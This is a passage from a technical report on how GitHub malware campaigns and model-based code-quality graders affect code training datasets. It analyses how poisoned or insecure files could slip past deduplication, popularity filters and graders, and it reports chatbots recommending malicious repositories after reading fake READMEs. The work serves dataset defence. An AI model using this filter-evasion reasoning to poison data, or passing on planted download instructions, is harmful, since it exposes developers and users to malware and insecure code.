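Whether a crawl captured the copied repositories would have depended first on its date. The archive snapshot behind *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, from September 2023, could contain copies from that summer, but it predates the mass copying that began in November. The Stack v3's crawl ended in August 2025, by which time GitHub had probably removed most of the copies. A crawl in early 2024 would have had the best chance of finding them, though it would still have missed most of those that GitHub deleted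 within hours.

The Ghost Network's repositories would have added little code to a training set. StarCoder2's pipeline reads READMEs but not the malware archives, which are attachments. The READMEs are written in Markdown, a simple format for web text, and 98% of the Markdown files left after duplicate removal went into StarCoder2's training data. A model could have learned from the READMEs to advertise pirated software, and perhaps to repeat a download link that no longer worked.

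The campaign that Apiiro reported would have contributed a good deal of code to training data, most of it harmless. The files that the attackers copied unchanged contain the original programmers' work, the lines they added contain the malware, and the automatic forks repeat both.

| Material | Rule against forks | Removal of exact duplicates | Removal of near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged files in an uploaded copy | no effect | keeps one copy | keeps one copy |
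| Files with an added loader | no effect | keeps the original and one copy of each altered version | usually keeps the original or one altered version |
| Automatic forks | removes them | keeps no additional text | keeps no additional text |
| The Ghost Network's READMEs | no effect unless the repository is a fork | keeps every variant | keeps roughly one per template |

A rule against forks misses the uploaded copies because GitHub doesn't label them as forks. These copies were also the most likely to survive GitHub's own removal. Forks that nobody had starred or changed are easy to filter out, because The Stack v3's star minimum for forks and StarCoder2's check for identical repositories would each remove them.

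The added loader makes the copied repository as a whole differ from the original, so it passes this test. Duplicate removal then checks its files one by one. Ben Allal and colleagues report that builders of earlier code models mostly removed only exact duplicates, which would have left both the clean file and the infected one. *Granite Code Models* (2024), on a family of open models from IBM, describes a stricter procedure that removes exact duplicates and then keeps one file from each group of near-duplicates.

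A loader usually changes too little of a file to prevent a match with the original, except in very short scripts. If the loader adds 20 tokens in the middle of a 50-token script, the similarity falls to 0.6, and with the example settings from the chapter on StarCoder2, the two files match only 42% of the time. Copies with the same loader still match each other, so at most one of them would remain alongside the original.

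When the files do match, the builder's ranking decides which one stays, and the automatic forks could have helped the attackers by accident. Chopra reports that BigCode's program compares stars before forks, so the original would win if it had even one more star than the copy. But the attackers chose obscure projects, some of which may have had no stars, and in that case thousands of forks would put the malicious copy first. Removing the forks might not have changed this if the builder relied on the displayed number, because Apiiro saw repositories that still displayed thousands of forks after GitHub had deleted them.

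UltraData-Code's procedure, described by Tu and colleagues, would offer less protection because it keeps half of every group of near-duplicates. Given one original and 1,000 infected copies, it would keep 501 files, at least 500 of them infected. Removing exact duplicates first would prevent most of this if the copies carried the same loader.

File rules could also remove some infected files. The 521 spaces that hide the malicious command from a person viewing the file also make its line very long, which may push the file over StarCoder2's limit on line length. But if duplicate removal runs first and keeps the infected copy instead of the clean one, the line-length rule could then delete the infected copy, leaving the dataset with neither.

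Popularity filters would have treated the campaigns differently. The Ghost Network's repositories had plenty of stars, and in one case about 380 accounts starred some 30 repositories. The repositories that Sophos found averaged 2.78 stars, so most would probably have failed a five-star minimum. Their owners made them look active with an average of 4,446 commits each, nearly all of them automatic.

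### Malware as training data

Malware of this kind is written to run on a victim's computer, and its developers have no reason to care what a model learns from it. The poisoned files in earlier chapters, by contrast, were designed to teach a model a particular suggestion. Still, the loaders tended to appear in similar kinds of programs, such as Discord bots and cryptocurrency tools, so a model might conceivably learn to add suspicious download commands to such programs. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

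The number of infected files could have been large enough to matter. Suppose the attackers copied 500 projects with ten Python files each, altered every file, and displaced the original in half of the cases. The dataset would then contain 2,500 infected files, no matter how many times the attackers had copied each project. That is about 0.004% of the Python files used to train the largest StarCoder2 model, but more than 15 times the 160 poisoned files in the *TrojanPuzzle* experiments. Those experiments fine-tuned a small model, so the comparison doesn't show that 2,500 infected files would change a large model's behaviour.

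BigCode's antivirus scan might have caught some of them, but it detected only known malware, and a loader may look like an ordinary download command until someone decrypts the address it contacts.

### The argument that the danger was overstated

Arnica, another security company, asked in *Malicious Code Campaign on GitHub Repos* (2026) whether the campaign deserved so much attention. The original projects were unharmed. To infect anyone, the attackers had to get a developer to choose the wrong copy, download it and run it, and even then the malware would at first affect only that developer's computer. Arnica saw a greater risk if the developer brought the copy into a company's repositories, where colleagues would tend to trust it.

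This is a fair objection to the figure of 100,000, which counts repositories, not victims. Apiiro did not report how many people the copies had infected. The Ghost Network shows that persuasion can work, though. Terefos reports more than 1,300 infections in under four days in one campaign and over 1,050 in two weeks in another. The second figure comes from a statistics page on the attackers' server. Arnica advises developers to be wary of repositories with few stars, no recent commits or no releases, but the Ghost Network supplied fake stars and releases, and the repositories Sophos found had automated commits.

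A crawler downloads a malicious copy of a repository because the copy is public, whether or not it would have fooled a developer. The main things that can keep it out of a dataset are GitHub's moderators and the dataset builder's filters. This is an inference, since none of these security companies traced a cloned repository into a training set. The criminals would also gain little from this, because malware stored as text in a dataset doesn't steal passwords.

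Someone who did want to influence a model would do better with harmless-looking code that differs from file to file than with copied malware. By 2026, attackers were using language models to write repositories instead of copying existing ones, as the next chapter describes.

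## FakeGit and repositories written with language models

FakeGit is an operation that spreads malware through thousands of copied and invented GitHub projects. Like the groups behind the 2024 campaigns, its operators steal passwords, and no investigator has reported that they care what language models learn. But their repositories look more like legitimate projects than those in the earlier campaigns did, and many have stayed online for months. Several security companies believe that language models wrote some of the text. That would matter for training data, because duplicate removal catches copied text far more reliably than newly written text.

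### The size of the operation

*AgentBaiting* (July 2026), a report by Island, which makes a browser for businesses, counts about 7,600 malicious repositories from about 6,600 profiles. About 1,400 of the repositories involved AI. More than 800 posed as add-ons for AI agents, either Skills (folders of instructions that an agent loads for a task) or MCP servers (programs that connect an agent to services such as email or a database). In April, the busiest month, the attackers created nearly 300 AI-related repositories.

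A typical README has instructions to download a ZIP archive, unpack it and run the program inside. The archive holds a small launcher, a renamed interpreter for the programming language Lua, and a Lua program disguised as a text or icon file. The Lua program, SmartLoader, schedules itself to run again later and downloads StealC, a tool that copies saved passwords and active browser sessions. Island counted more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the repositories. The number of victims is unknown because the count may include automated downloads and people who never ran the program.

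Apiiro, which had reported the copying campaign of 2023 and 2024, published a larger count in October. IT-Administrator's *Über 17.600 GitHub-Repositories verbreiten Malware* reports the count as at least 17,610 repositories and more than 15,000 accounts. On 4 and 5 October, the attackers changed nearly 14,000 repositories within 34 hours, at up to 2,999 an hour. They mostly replaced the download links in the READMEs, so the same repositories linked to different archives. The Stargazers Ghost Network had repaired its links in much the same way in 2024, on a far smaller scale.

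These totals don't prove that FakeGit more than doubled in three months, because Apiiro may have found a larger part of it. The October update is firmer evidence because it shows that nearly 14,000 of the repositories, which would be about 80% of Apiiro's total, were online at about the same time. The speed of the change also suggests that one group controlled them. Even so, Apiiro's 17,610 repositories are only about one in 36,000 of the 630 million that GitHub reported in 2025.

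### A developer's search and GitHub's response

Orchid, a developer working alone, had found 10,000 such repositories in June. *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware* (Orchid, 2026) describes how Orchid looked up one of their own projects on Bing and found a stranger's repository with the same name and description. The copy contained every commit from the original, and GitHub listed Orchid as a contributor. One new commit added a ZIP archive link to the README. The copy's owner deleted that commit and published it again every few hours.

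Orchid then searched for this pattern across GitHub. Checking every repository would have taken about a year, so Orchid used GH Archive, the activity log that StarScout also used, to find frequently updated repositories. The first search found only 14 matches. When Orchid checked them again, all 14 had last changed 20 hours earlier, so Orchid had been wrong to assume an update every few hours. A wider search, for repositories with 1 to 24 updates in 24 hours, found 40,000, of which 10,000 fitted the rest of the pattern.

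The first set of conditions thus missed more than 99% of the repositories that the second set found. Island and Apiiro could have missed repositories for similar reasons, so their totals are best read as minimums. Orchid's list may also include a few harmless projects that match its pattern of updates and links.

GitHub took about six weeks to remove the first two copies that Orchid reported. It deleted the 10,000 listed repositories within hours of the article appearing, according to Orchid Files' *What does GitHub's security team even do?*, which came out a month later. A few hours after publishing the article, Orchid ran the script again and added the new repositories it found, but GitHub left those online for the whole month.

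Some of the repositories were more than a year old in June 2026, so they may have been online when The Stack v3's crawl ended in August 2025. A crawler would probably have found a much larger share of them than of the 2024 copies, most of which disappeared within hours.

Checking repositories against public lists of malicious links would help dataset builders catch only a minority of the malicious ones. About 71% of the repositories that Apiiro found were missing from the data it examined from URLhaus, one such list. Listing also did little to get the malware removed, since 99.96% of the ZIP files already on the list were still available for download, according to IT-Administrator.

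### Whether it is all one campaign

The archives closely match SmartLoader, although Orchid did not identify the malware. Each archive contained a command script, an executable with a name such as "loader" or "luajit", a text-like file and a Lua library. Trend Micro's *AI-Assisted Fake GitHub Repositories Fuel SmartLoader and LummaStealer Distribution* lists the same four parts in a SmartLoader archive from 2025. Netskope's *Developers in the Crosshairs* (2026) lists them in an archive from copied AI projects.

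The security company Netskope traced those projects to an operation it had named TroyDen's lure factory in March, and one of its software's detection names for the malware contains "FakeGit". In April, *Cloned, Loaded, and Stolen* (Fielenbach, 2026) had described 109 more repositories with SmartLoader and StealC. VPN Central's *Hackers Used 10,000 Fake GitHub Repositories to Spread Trojan Malware* attributes these repositories to a campaign similar to the one Orchid found.

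Shared malware doesn't prove that one group is responsible, because criminals sell and rent their tools. Netskope reports that one of the programs SmartLoader installed is offered to other criminals as a service. A shared control system is better evidence of a single group. Island, Netskope and Apiiro all report that SmartLoader looks up its server's current address in a record on the Polygon blockchain, a public ledger, but their reports don't establish that every sample uses the same record.

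Orchid's repositories therefore probably belonged to FakeGit. Orchid and Island both published full lists, but nobody seems to have compared them to see how far they overlap. Without that comparison, adding the 10,000, 7,600 and 17,610 together could count many repositories two or three times. The total would also mix repositories that GitHub deleted in June with others that were online in October.

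### What changed since 2024

The earlier copying campaign relied heavily on automatic forks, whereas the copies Orchid found were new repositories, each under a different account. Island's and Apiiro's figures also work out to fewer than 1.2 repositories per account. Limiting the number of repositories per account would therefore remove very few of these repositories.

The copied history is a bigger change. Sophos had found malicious repositories with thousands of automated commits, which look odd to anyone who reads them. A FakeGit copy can instead have years of sensible commits that real people made in the original project. If the original met Ciniselli and colleagues' minimums for commits and contributors, the copy would meet them on its first day.

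A dataset builder could also use the commit history to connect a copy to its original without a fork label. Git identifies each commit by a hash of its contents and the history before it, so a faithful copy has the same identifiers as the original.

| Signal | What FakeGit's operators do | Published rule that this could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Fork label | upload the copy as a new repository | The Stack v3's five-star minimum for forks |
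| Commits and contributors | copy the original's history | the minimums of Ciniselli and colleagues |
| Recent activity | keep changing the README | StarCoder2's preference for the latest commit between equally popular copies |
| Popularity | collect some stars, or enter projects that already have them | star minimums, and rules that keep the most-starred copy |
| A developer's reputation | imitate a real profile or take over a real account | none of the published pipelines covered so far checks this |

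Most of the copies can be useful to the attackers without many stars. One copied the name of a collection of Claude Skills that has more than 67,000 stars. The copy had gained 63 stars and 18 forks, which Island thought made it look established at a glance. It would also have met PolyCoder's 50-star minimum. Island gives star counts for six of its ten example repositories, and they range from 5 to 90. Island chose the examples, so they can't show what share of the whole operation would pass a star filter, and Island doesn't establish whether the stars were fake.

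Orchid wondered why the attackers copied new projects instead of popular ones. In Apiiro's count, however, 4,551 of 17,610 repositories, or about a quarter, used the names of projects with at least 50 stars. The rest may well fit Orchid's description. The original's popularity affects which version a dataset builder keeps. A popular original will nearly always outrank its copy, but if neither has any stars or forks, FakeGit's constant updates could give its copy the advantage under StarCoder2's rule.

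About 700 of the accounts seem to have belonged to real developers before the attackers took them over. Apiiro confirmed only 219 of them as established accounts, using independent records of earlier activity. The attackers also used hijacked accounts to put malware into about 270 of other people's projects, including shared software projects and training exercises. IT-Administrator reports that the attackers were still using some of these accounts months after apparently taking them over.

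For dataset selection, hijacked accounts are the most serious change. Unlike a copy, a hijacked project has the original's genuine stars, contributors and history. If someone inserted insecure code into one of its source files, a rule that keeps the most-starred copy would favour the altered file over clean copies elsewhere. This risk follows from how the rule works, and the published accounts of FakeGit do not report that its operators have done this.

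Other attackers have hijacked many more accounts. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* describes a campaign that used 4,837 hijacked accounts to open pull requests across 61,764 repositories. Pull requests are the largest source in Nvidia's training mixture for coding agents. However, anyone can open a pull request in most public projects, and a maintainer still has to accept it.

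### The evidence for machine-written repositories

Security companies often describe the repositories in these campaigns as AI-generated. Most of their evidence concerns READMEs or names, and none of it shows that a language model wrote a working program for any of them. Direct evidence, such as the attackers' prompts or the script that called the model, would establish machine authorship, but none of the published accounts seems to include any.

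Trend Micro made the most detailed case in 2025, concluding that a language model had helped write the READMEs because they had too many emoji, unnatural phrasing, a clickable logo and a very orderly structure. The inference is plausible, but these features would be weak evidence that a repository is malicious, because many honest developers also use language models to write documentation. The repository that Trend Micro described contained only a README, so it had no program that a model could have written.

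A short summary on a personal website, also titled *AI-Assisted Fake GitHub Repositories Fuel SmartLoader and LummaStealer Distribution*, expands the claim by saying that the fake repositories have "realistic code structures". Trend Micro's own description does not support this, since the repository it describes contains only a README.

In March 2026, Netskope reported more than 300 malicious packages, disguised as AI tools, game cheats and cryptocurrency bots, among other things. It suspected the attackers had used AI because they had systematically used names from biology, medicine and old-fashioned Latin. A language model could easily produce such names, but so could a simple script with a word list. A subheading in Help Net Security's *GitHub-hosted malware campaign uses split payload to evade detection* calls it an "AI-assisted malware campaign" without qualification, but the text below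 is more tentative.

The same investigation found working code in one repository, which claimed to offer an easy way to install the AI assistant OpenClaw. Before the repository became public, a real developer, who had a project with 568 stars, contributed installation scripts and configuration files at the attackers' invitation. Netskope thought this person might have acted in good faith. The attackers' other accounts added stars and forks. Little about the code would have led a crawler to exclude it.

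IT-Administrator reports that Apiiro also found signs that the attackers used generative AI to write READMEs and then published them automatically, but it does not specify the signs. Orchid Files describes READMEs with nearly identical headings across the repositories, each heading with an emoji. A model given the same prompt many times could produce that pattern, but so could a script that inserts each project's name into a template.

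| Claim | Basis | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A model helped write the READMEs that Trend Micro examined | style and layout | inferred |
| The fake repositories had realistic code | one phrase in a summary | asserted, and at odds with Trend Micro's description |
| A model generated the names that Netskope found | unusual vocabulary used systematically | inferred |
| A model wrote READMEs for FakeGit | signs that Apiiro found | inferred |
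| A model wrote working programs for these repositories | no example | not shown |

Other companies have repeated the general claim. The headline of Gatewatcher's *SmartLoader*, for example, describes a campaign that hijacks generative AI, but a headline alone is only an assertion. The word "fabricated" is also easy to overinterpret. The Hacker News writes that the attackers either invented their repositories or copied them from real projects. An invented repository needs only a name, a description and a download button. One supposed connector for the data service Databricks advertised 263 tools, but Island found only the malware in its archive.

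The attackers had little reason to generate programs. Their victims read the README and download the archive, and few are likely to study the source code first. When a repository needs code to look convincing, attackers can copy a real project for free, and it will look more convincing than most generated ones would. This absence of evidence therefore reveals little about what language models could do for an attacker who wanted to influence training data. A later chapter covers Poison Fountain, which distributes deliberately incorrect code.

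### What a code dataset would receive

Apiiro examined a sample of 441 repositories that the attackers had updated, and 97% of the changes affected only the README. In 88% of cases, the new link led to a ZIP archive that Apiiro had already confirmed as SmartLoader. Code datasets contain text files, so they would normally leave out the archive. Even if a builder unpacked it, the malicious Lua program would exceed StarCoder2's limit of 1,000 characters per line, because it is about 300 kilobytes of text on a single line.

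The 97% figure covers only the updates, not what the attackers did when they first uploaded the projects. Two other investigations suggest that the attackers usually left the source code unchanged. Orchid found a single change to the README in the copies, and VPN Central's *109 fake GitHub repositories spread SmartLoader and StealC malware* reports that the repositories in Fielenbach's study kept most of their original source code. Some exceptions are likely, and IT-Administrator gives no details about the remaining 3% of Apiiro's sample (about 13 repositories).

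A crawler would therefore mostly collect ordinary code that honest programmers wrote. As with the 2024 copies, duplicate removal would keep only one copy of each unchanged file.

Only the README could add something new to the training data. If the attackers just inserted a link, the README would still closely resemble the original, and near-duplicate removal would usually keep one of the two. If they wrote a new README, it could be kept alongside the original, depending on how closely it resembled the thousands of other replacements. Nobody appears to have measured that resemblance. If all 17,610 repositories had rewritten READMEs and duplicate removal discarded nine tenths of them, about 1,760 would remain, and a pipeline like StarCoder2's would probably keep nearly all of those.

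A model trained on these READMEs might learn to recommend downloading an archive and running whatever is inside, or so few examples might have no noticeable effect. No published experiment seems to have tested this. Island did test how AI systems respond when they find such READMEs through a web search. Gemini and ChatGPT recommended the same malicious repository to someone who wanted a free connector for Walmart's data. In one run, Claude Code preferred a legitimate project but also gave a malicious project's installation steps as an alternative. In other runs, it inspected the malicious repository more closely and refused to recommend it.

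Those systems read the text while answering a question, so the tests show that a fake README can mislead a model without any training on it, but not that training on it would have the same effect. The READMEs can also reach datasets that contain no GitHub files. Island found more than 600 listings for the malicious projects on public directories of AI tools. Some of these directories reproduce the attackers' instructions in full, and a crawler that collects ordinary web pages could pick them up.

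## Seed-Coder: a language model that grades code

Most filters in earlier chapters use a repository's stars, the shape of a file or its resemblance to other files. They can't show whether a short, original, readable program does its job well. Some dataset builders now use language models to judge that. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, relied on this method for Seed-Coder, a family of code models with 8 billion parameters, and published the instructions it gave the judging model.

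The ByteDance team objected to hand-written rules because they conflict with one another, take a lot of work to maintain and reflect their authors' tastes. One programmer may keep heavily commented files because comments explain the code, while another may drop them because comments dilute it. According to *Seed-Coder*, OpenCoder's pipeline contains more than 130 such rules.

### How the team built the scorer

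The team first removed exact and near-duplicate repositories and files, along with files that had syntax errors. This reduced the raw data by about 98%, far more than the later grading did.

A large language model could in principle grade every remaining file, but this would take an enormous amount of computing time. Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* that a model with 70 billion parameters needed 19,477 GPU hours to grade 20.8 million Python samples. At that rate, the 3.98 billion files that UltraData-Code had left after duplicate removal would take about 3.7 million GPU hours. Dataset builders therefore usually train a small model on a large model's grades for a sample of files, as UltraData-Code's builders did.

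Seed-Coder's team sampled 222,066 files in 21 languages, including nearly 27,000 in Python, and had DeepSeek-V2-Chat grade them by four criteria.

| Criterion | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|
| Readability | a reasonable number of comments, good names, consistent formatting |
| Modularity | functions that aren't too long and each have a clear task |
| Clarity | little repetition, no large blocks of disabled code or stray debugging output, clear intentions |
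| Reusability | no syntax or logical errors, little hard-coded data, complete functions that other projects could use |

The prompt also required a score of zero for automatically generated files and for files that were mostly settings, data or trivial logic. It did not mention security or malware.

DeepSeek explained each grade before giving a number from 0 to 10, but the team kept only the number. It then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters to predict that number from the file. Training reduced the mean squared error,

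MSE = (1/n) × Σ (predicted score − DeepSeek's score)²

where n is the number of files.

On 1,178 test files, the small model's predictions were off by 0.91 points on average. The error was 1.37 points when the team gave every score from 0 to 10 equal weight, and the model had trouble recognising files that deserved a zero. These figures measure only how closely its grades matched DeepSeek's. To check DeepSeek itself, the team compared its grades with those of GPT-4 Turbo and another DeepSeek model and found them consistent. This makes it less likely that the grades reflect one model's quirks, but all three models could miss the same flaws.

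The small model then graded the whole GitHub collection, and the team dropped roughly the lowest-scoring 10% of files, leaving about a trillion unique tokens in 89 languages. To show the benefit, *Seed-Coder* plots benchmark scores during training with minimal rules and with the language-model filters, but it doesn't state the size of the gain alongside the graph. The finished models performed well, but their results don't separate the filter's effect from that of the team's many other choices about data and training.

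In the formula from the first chapter, this stage has a pass rate of about 0.9 for files in general and probably close to 1 for a neatly written planted file.

Seed-Coder still used popularity to select part of its data. Its team collected 74 million commits from 140,000 repositories with at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance activity, which yielded about 100 billion tokens. Fake stars could help a repository meet the star requirement. The maintenance requirement would probably exclude most of the short-lived repositories that StarScout found, but it might not exclude FakeGit's copies if a builder measures activity by commit dates, because those copies have borrowed histories.

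### Other ways to grade code

Developers were using models to grade code before Seed-Coder. Xing and colleagues report that the developers of Microsoft's Phi models, which began with phi-1 in 2023, had language models rate data by its "educational value". The ratings helped them find well-structured, thoroughly annotated code.

In the comparison of selection methods from the first chapter, Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 20,000 files in a similar way, from 1 to 5. They measured each file's usefulness by training a model with about a billion parameters on it for one step and checking whether the model's error on programming tasks fell. GPT-4o gave up to 90% of the files a 1 or 2. Usefulness tended to decline as the rating rose from 1 to 4, although the differences were very small and varied by task.

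*InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which covers a general language model, describes a process that relied more on people. The team trained a grader on roughly 50,000 labelled samples. Annotators checked the files that it had confidently placed at the top or bottom, then revised their guidelines, and the team repeated this three times. The grader agreed with people better in some programming languages than in others, and more training data did not help much, so the team used it only for languages where agreement was good.

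Cai and colleagues also tried rules and found that code style is "not a reliable quality metric", because it caused them to reject too much useful but untidy code. A data poisoner would benefit from the opposite mistake, when a filter accepts harmful code because it is tidy. Cai and colleagues also noted that a widely recognised repository may be too complex for a beginner, which is another reason to doubt that popular code makes the best teaching material.

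For SwallowCode, a Python dataset, Fujii and colleagues compared several filters by further training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each version of the data. They first removed files with invalid syntax, which cut about 41 million samples to 37 million. They then ran a linter, a program that checks code for style problems and likely mistakes, and kept the 24.1 million samples that scored at least 7 out of 10. Filtering with the linter improved HumanEval results by more than a point. This seems to conflict with InternLM2's finding about style, although the linter checks for more than style and the gain was small.

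Fujii and colleagues also had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model grade every sample on ten criteria, such as naming, comments and error handling, and dropped samples that scored below 6. This raised the HumanEval score by less than one point over linter filtering, a difference of fewer than two problems. The score of the model trained on linter-filtered data moved by 0.7 points between two stages of training, so the gain may have been due to chance. The researchers left grading out of the final pipeline and rewrote the code instead.

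*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), on a model from the Chinese retailer JD.com, describes a pipeline that uses both methods. A 32-billion-parameter model graded each sample ten times, and the team kept the lowest grade to reduce the effect of chance. The team then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict those grades.

Taking the lowest grade could help with flaws that a judge detects only sometimes. If the judge had a 10% chance of detecting a flaw in each reading and lowered the grade whenever it did, ten independent readings would catch the flaw 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But the description of the code grader doesn't list the grading criteria, so it is unclear whether a security flaw would lower the grade.

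| Dataset or model | Who supplied the grades | Labelled samples | How the builders used the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 | a model's predictions, corrected by people | about 50,000 | dropped 13.3% of the data, trained on the top 16.8% several times |
| Seed-Coder | DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 222,066 | dropped the lowest 10% or so |
| Stack-Edu | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 500,000 | kept 125 billion of about 450 billion tokens |
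| SwallowCode (trial only) | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | graded every sample directly | dropped samples below 6 out of 10 |
| JoyAI-LLM Flash | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | not stated | sorted data into medium and high quality |

(The details of Stack-Edu, a filtered version of the StarCoder2 data, come from Fujii and colleagues.)

Like a star minimum, a strict grading filter can increase the share of planted files in a dataset if those files pass it. Stack-Edu kept about 28% of its source data, so if every planted file were tidy enough to pass, their share would be about 3.6 times as large as before. Under Seed-Coder's cut-off, it would grow by only about a ninth. The increase would matter most if the builder repeated the remaining files, as InternLM2's developers did with their top-scoring data.

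### Two functions that differ in one setting

Suppose two Python files each contain a function that encrypts customer records. Both functions have a sensible name, a short description and the same tidy layout. One uses a modern encryption mode that hides repeated patterns in the data and detects tampering, while the other uses ECB, the outdated mode from the first poisoning experiments, which leaves those patterns visible.

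Readability, modularity and clarity can't distinguish the function that uses ECB from the one that uses a secure modern mode, because both are equally well named, do one thing and make their purpose obvious. The insecure function might even score slightly higher because it takes fewer lines. A modern mode typically needs a fresh value for each message, which the program has to create and store with the result, while ECB doesn't.

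Of the four criteria, only reusability might help, because it includes the absence of logical errors. A knowledgeable judge could argue that a function meant to keep data secret contains a logical error if it reveals patterns in that data. But the function runs, and decrypting its output returns the original record, so another judge could reasonably find no error. A large model has probably learned that ECB is unsafe, but safety wasn't one of the criteria in Seed-Coder's prompt, so the model would have had to identify the problem unprompted and lower the score for it.

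Even then, the small scorer might not learn to do the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 5,000 of the 222,066 graded files used ECB (about 44 files) and that DeepSeek took a point off half of them. A scorer that missed all 22 deductions but was otherwise perfect would have a mean squared error of 22 ÷ 222,066, or about 0.0001. The real scorer's average error of 0.91 means its mean squared error on the test files was at least 0.83, more than 8,000 times as large. Training would therefore reduce the error far more by refining the scorer's judgement of common features, such as comments and repetition.

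The small model also never received DeepSeek's explanations. Without them, it would need enough similar examples to learn whether a lower score was due to the encryption mode or an awkward variable name.

A small model trained on thousands of examples labelled as insecure could probably learn to spot ECB, which usually appears by name in the file. But labels for general quality contain little information about security. Xing and colleagues trained a small model to predict how useful a file would be for training. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.16 with the measured values, and labelling 80,000 samples instead of 20,000 barely changed this. Usefulness is a different property from security, but the result shows that a small model can fail to learn a subtle judgement even with many labels.

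The cut-off would also have to be strict enough to remove the insecure function. If the secure function scored 8 and the insecure one 7, a filter that dropped only the lowest-scoring tenth would almost certainly keep both.

*Seed-Coder* includes a real example of tidy code that is wrong. A documented Python function is meant to print a description for each range of temperatures, but it prints "Freezing" only if the temperature is both below zero and above one, which is impossible. The team used the function to show that handwritten rules can miss subtle mistakes. A grader that bases much of its score on comments and structure could miss them too.

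### Whether presentation can change the grade

Seed-Coder's developers graded web pages about code and found a bias towards presentation when they compared scores across types of website. Documentation and shopping sites scored higher because of their standard formatting, while forums scored lower despite containing useful material. The developers then tried to correct the bias.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, measured how presentation affects the quality scores of ordinary prose. They instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. They then scored both versions with three quality classifiers, including the one used to build FineWeb-Edu, a large set of educational web pages.

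| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, Wikipedia style | Low-scoring documents that passed at a cut-off of 3 after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |

According to the abstract, the decision from FineWeb-Edu's classifier would be reversed for about 7% of documents, but in the detailed results the figure is 6% for that classifier and just over 7% for one of the others. In either case, the change let in documents that the filter would otherwise have rejected. Average scores from FineWeb-Edu's classifier also rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

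The rewriting may have improved some documents, which would partly justify their higher scores. The researchers also acknowledge that automatic rewriting makes mistakes, so the percentages are approximate. To find the source of the bias, they asked people to grade 100 documents using the same instructions as the language model that labels data for such classifiers. People's scores were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's. This suggests that the classifiers' bias toward high scores came partly from that model, though the researchers had chosen documents whose scores changed most after rewriting.

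All of this concerns prose. Code differs, for example because a builder can run it or check its syntax, but language models that judge code also respond to presentation. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested language models that decide whether a program is correct. Superficial changes, such as longer variable names or comments asserting that the code was right, led judges to accept incorrect programs they had previously rejected. Attempts to reduce the bias did not remove it.

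Those judges assessed whether code was correct, which is a different task from scoring training data, so their error rates may not carry over. But a scorer like Seed-Coder's could be easier to mislead in one respect, because its prompt explicitly rewards good names and comments, which should not affect a judgment of correctness. A polished file with a hidden flaw could therefore score well even when the scorer applies its criteria correctly.

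The size of the scorer also limits how much of a file it can read. The three prose classifiers can read only 512 tokens at once, which would cover just the opening of many source files. JD.com designed its code scorer for files of up to 32,000 tokens, so the scorer's input could include a flaw much further down.

### Rewriting code instead of dropping it

SwallowCode's developers got better results by having the large model rewrite code than by having it grade code. In the first pass, the model rewrote each sample to follow Google's style guide for Python, with clear names, descriptions and error handling. In the second, it made the code self-contained, replaced slow algorithms and expanded trivial examples. The first pass raised scores on HumanEval and a stricter version of it by 7 to 9 points, and the second added another 5 to 6. Fujii and colleagues estimate that rewriting took only 22%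 more computing time than grading.

Such rewriting could help against poisoned code. A model asked to follow best practices might replace ECB with a modern mode. It might also drop a malware loader, because the second pass is meant to produce self-contained code. Changing names and comments could also disrupt a targeted attack like that of Schuster and colleagues, which relies on text that recurs in one project, because the model would no longer train on the text that the project's programmers type.

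Rewriting the code would do much less against an untargeted attack. A rewriter can rename a program's own variables, but renaming a function from an encryption library would break the program. The line that sets the encryption mode would probably look much the same afterwards, and an insecure mode would remain unless the rewriter changed it.

The instructions give a rewriter little reason to replace ECB. Neither of SwallowCode's rewriting prompts mentions security, and JD.com's team told its rewriter to preserve the code's semantic intent. A rewriter could follow either set of instructions while keeping ECB and adding a neat description of how the function protects customer data. The flaw would then be in a cleaner file, with text that presents it as good practice. Models learned more from SwallowCode's rewritten programs than from the originals, so they might also learn a preserved flaw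 more readily, though these experiments measured only ability, not security.

Fujii and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting may preserve biases and insecure coding patterns from the source data. Rewriting can also introduce new mistakes. In a random sample of 100,000 files, 0.73% had syntax errors after the first pass and 0.46% after the second. Syntax errors are easy to detect, but the researchers considered it infeasible to find every other kind of mistake in a dataset of this size.

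*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) reports that rewriting training data before fine-tuning reduced the effect of backdoors and of poisoning without a trigger. The rewriter received harmless samples to draw on, and the paper argues mathematically that these make a harmless result more likely. The paper presents its work in terms of natural-language tasks, where a rewriter can often remove a strange phrase without changing the meaning. Its results therefore don't show whether a rewriter would remove an insecure setting that is part of what a program does.

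In related work on code, Tran and colleagues created a backdoor that responds to a programmer's formatting style. It still worked after they fine-tuned the poisoned model on harmless code in many styles. Rewriting the data before training might work better than trying to repair the model afterward.

A successful rewrite removes a planted flaw from the dataset only if it replaces the original file. SwallowCode replaces each sample with its new version. JD.com's team generated additional synthetic data from its filtered GitHub files, compared the new versions with the originals to remove duplicates, and kept those that scored above 7. This procedure suggests that the originals also stay in the training data. If they do, the flawed file remains even when its rewrite is safe, and a failed rewrite adds a second unsafe version.

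Rewriting also gives one model influence over the whole dataset. SwallowCode's rewriter changed function names to match Python conventions, and models trained on the result scored about 10 points lower on MBPP, mainly because the function names they wrote didn't match those in the tests. If a rewriter tended to use an insecure setting, whether because of its own training or because someone had poisoned it, it could add that setting to files that no attacker had touched.

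## Poison Fountain: deliberately wrong code tested against curation filters

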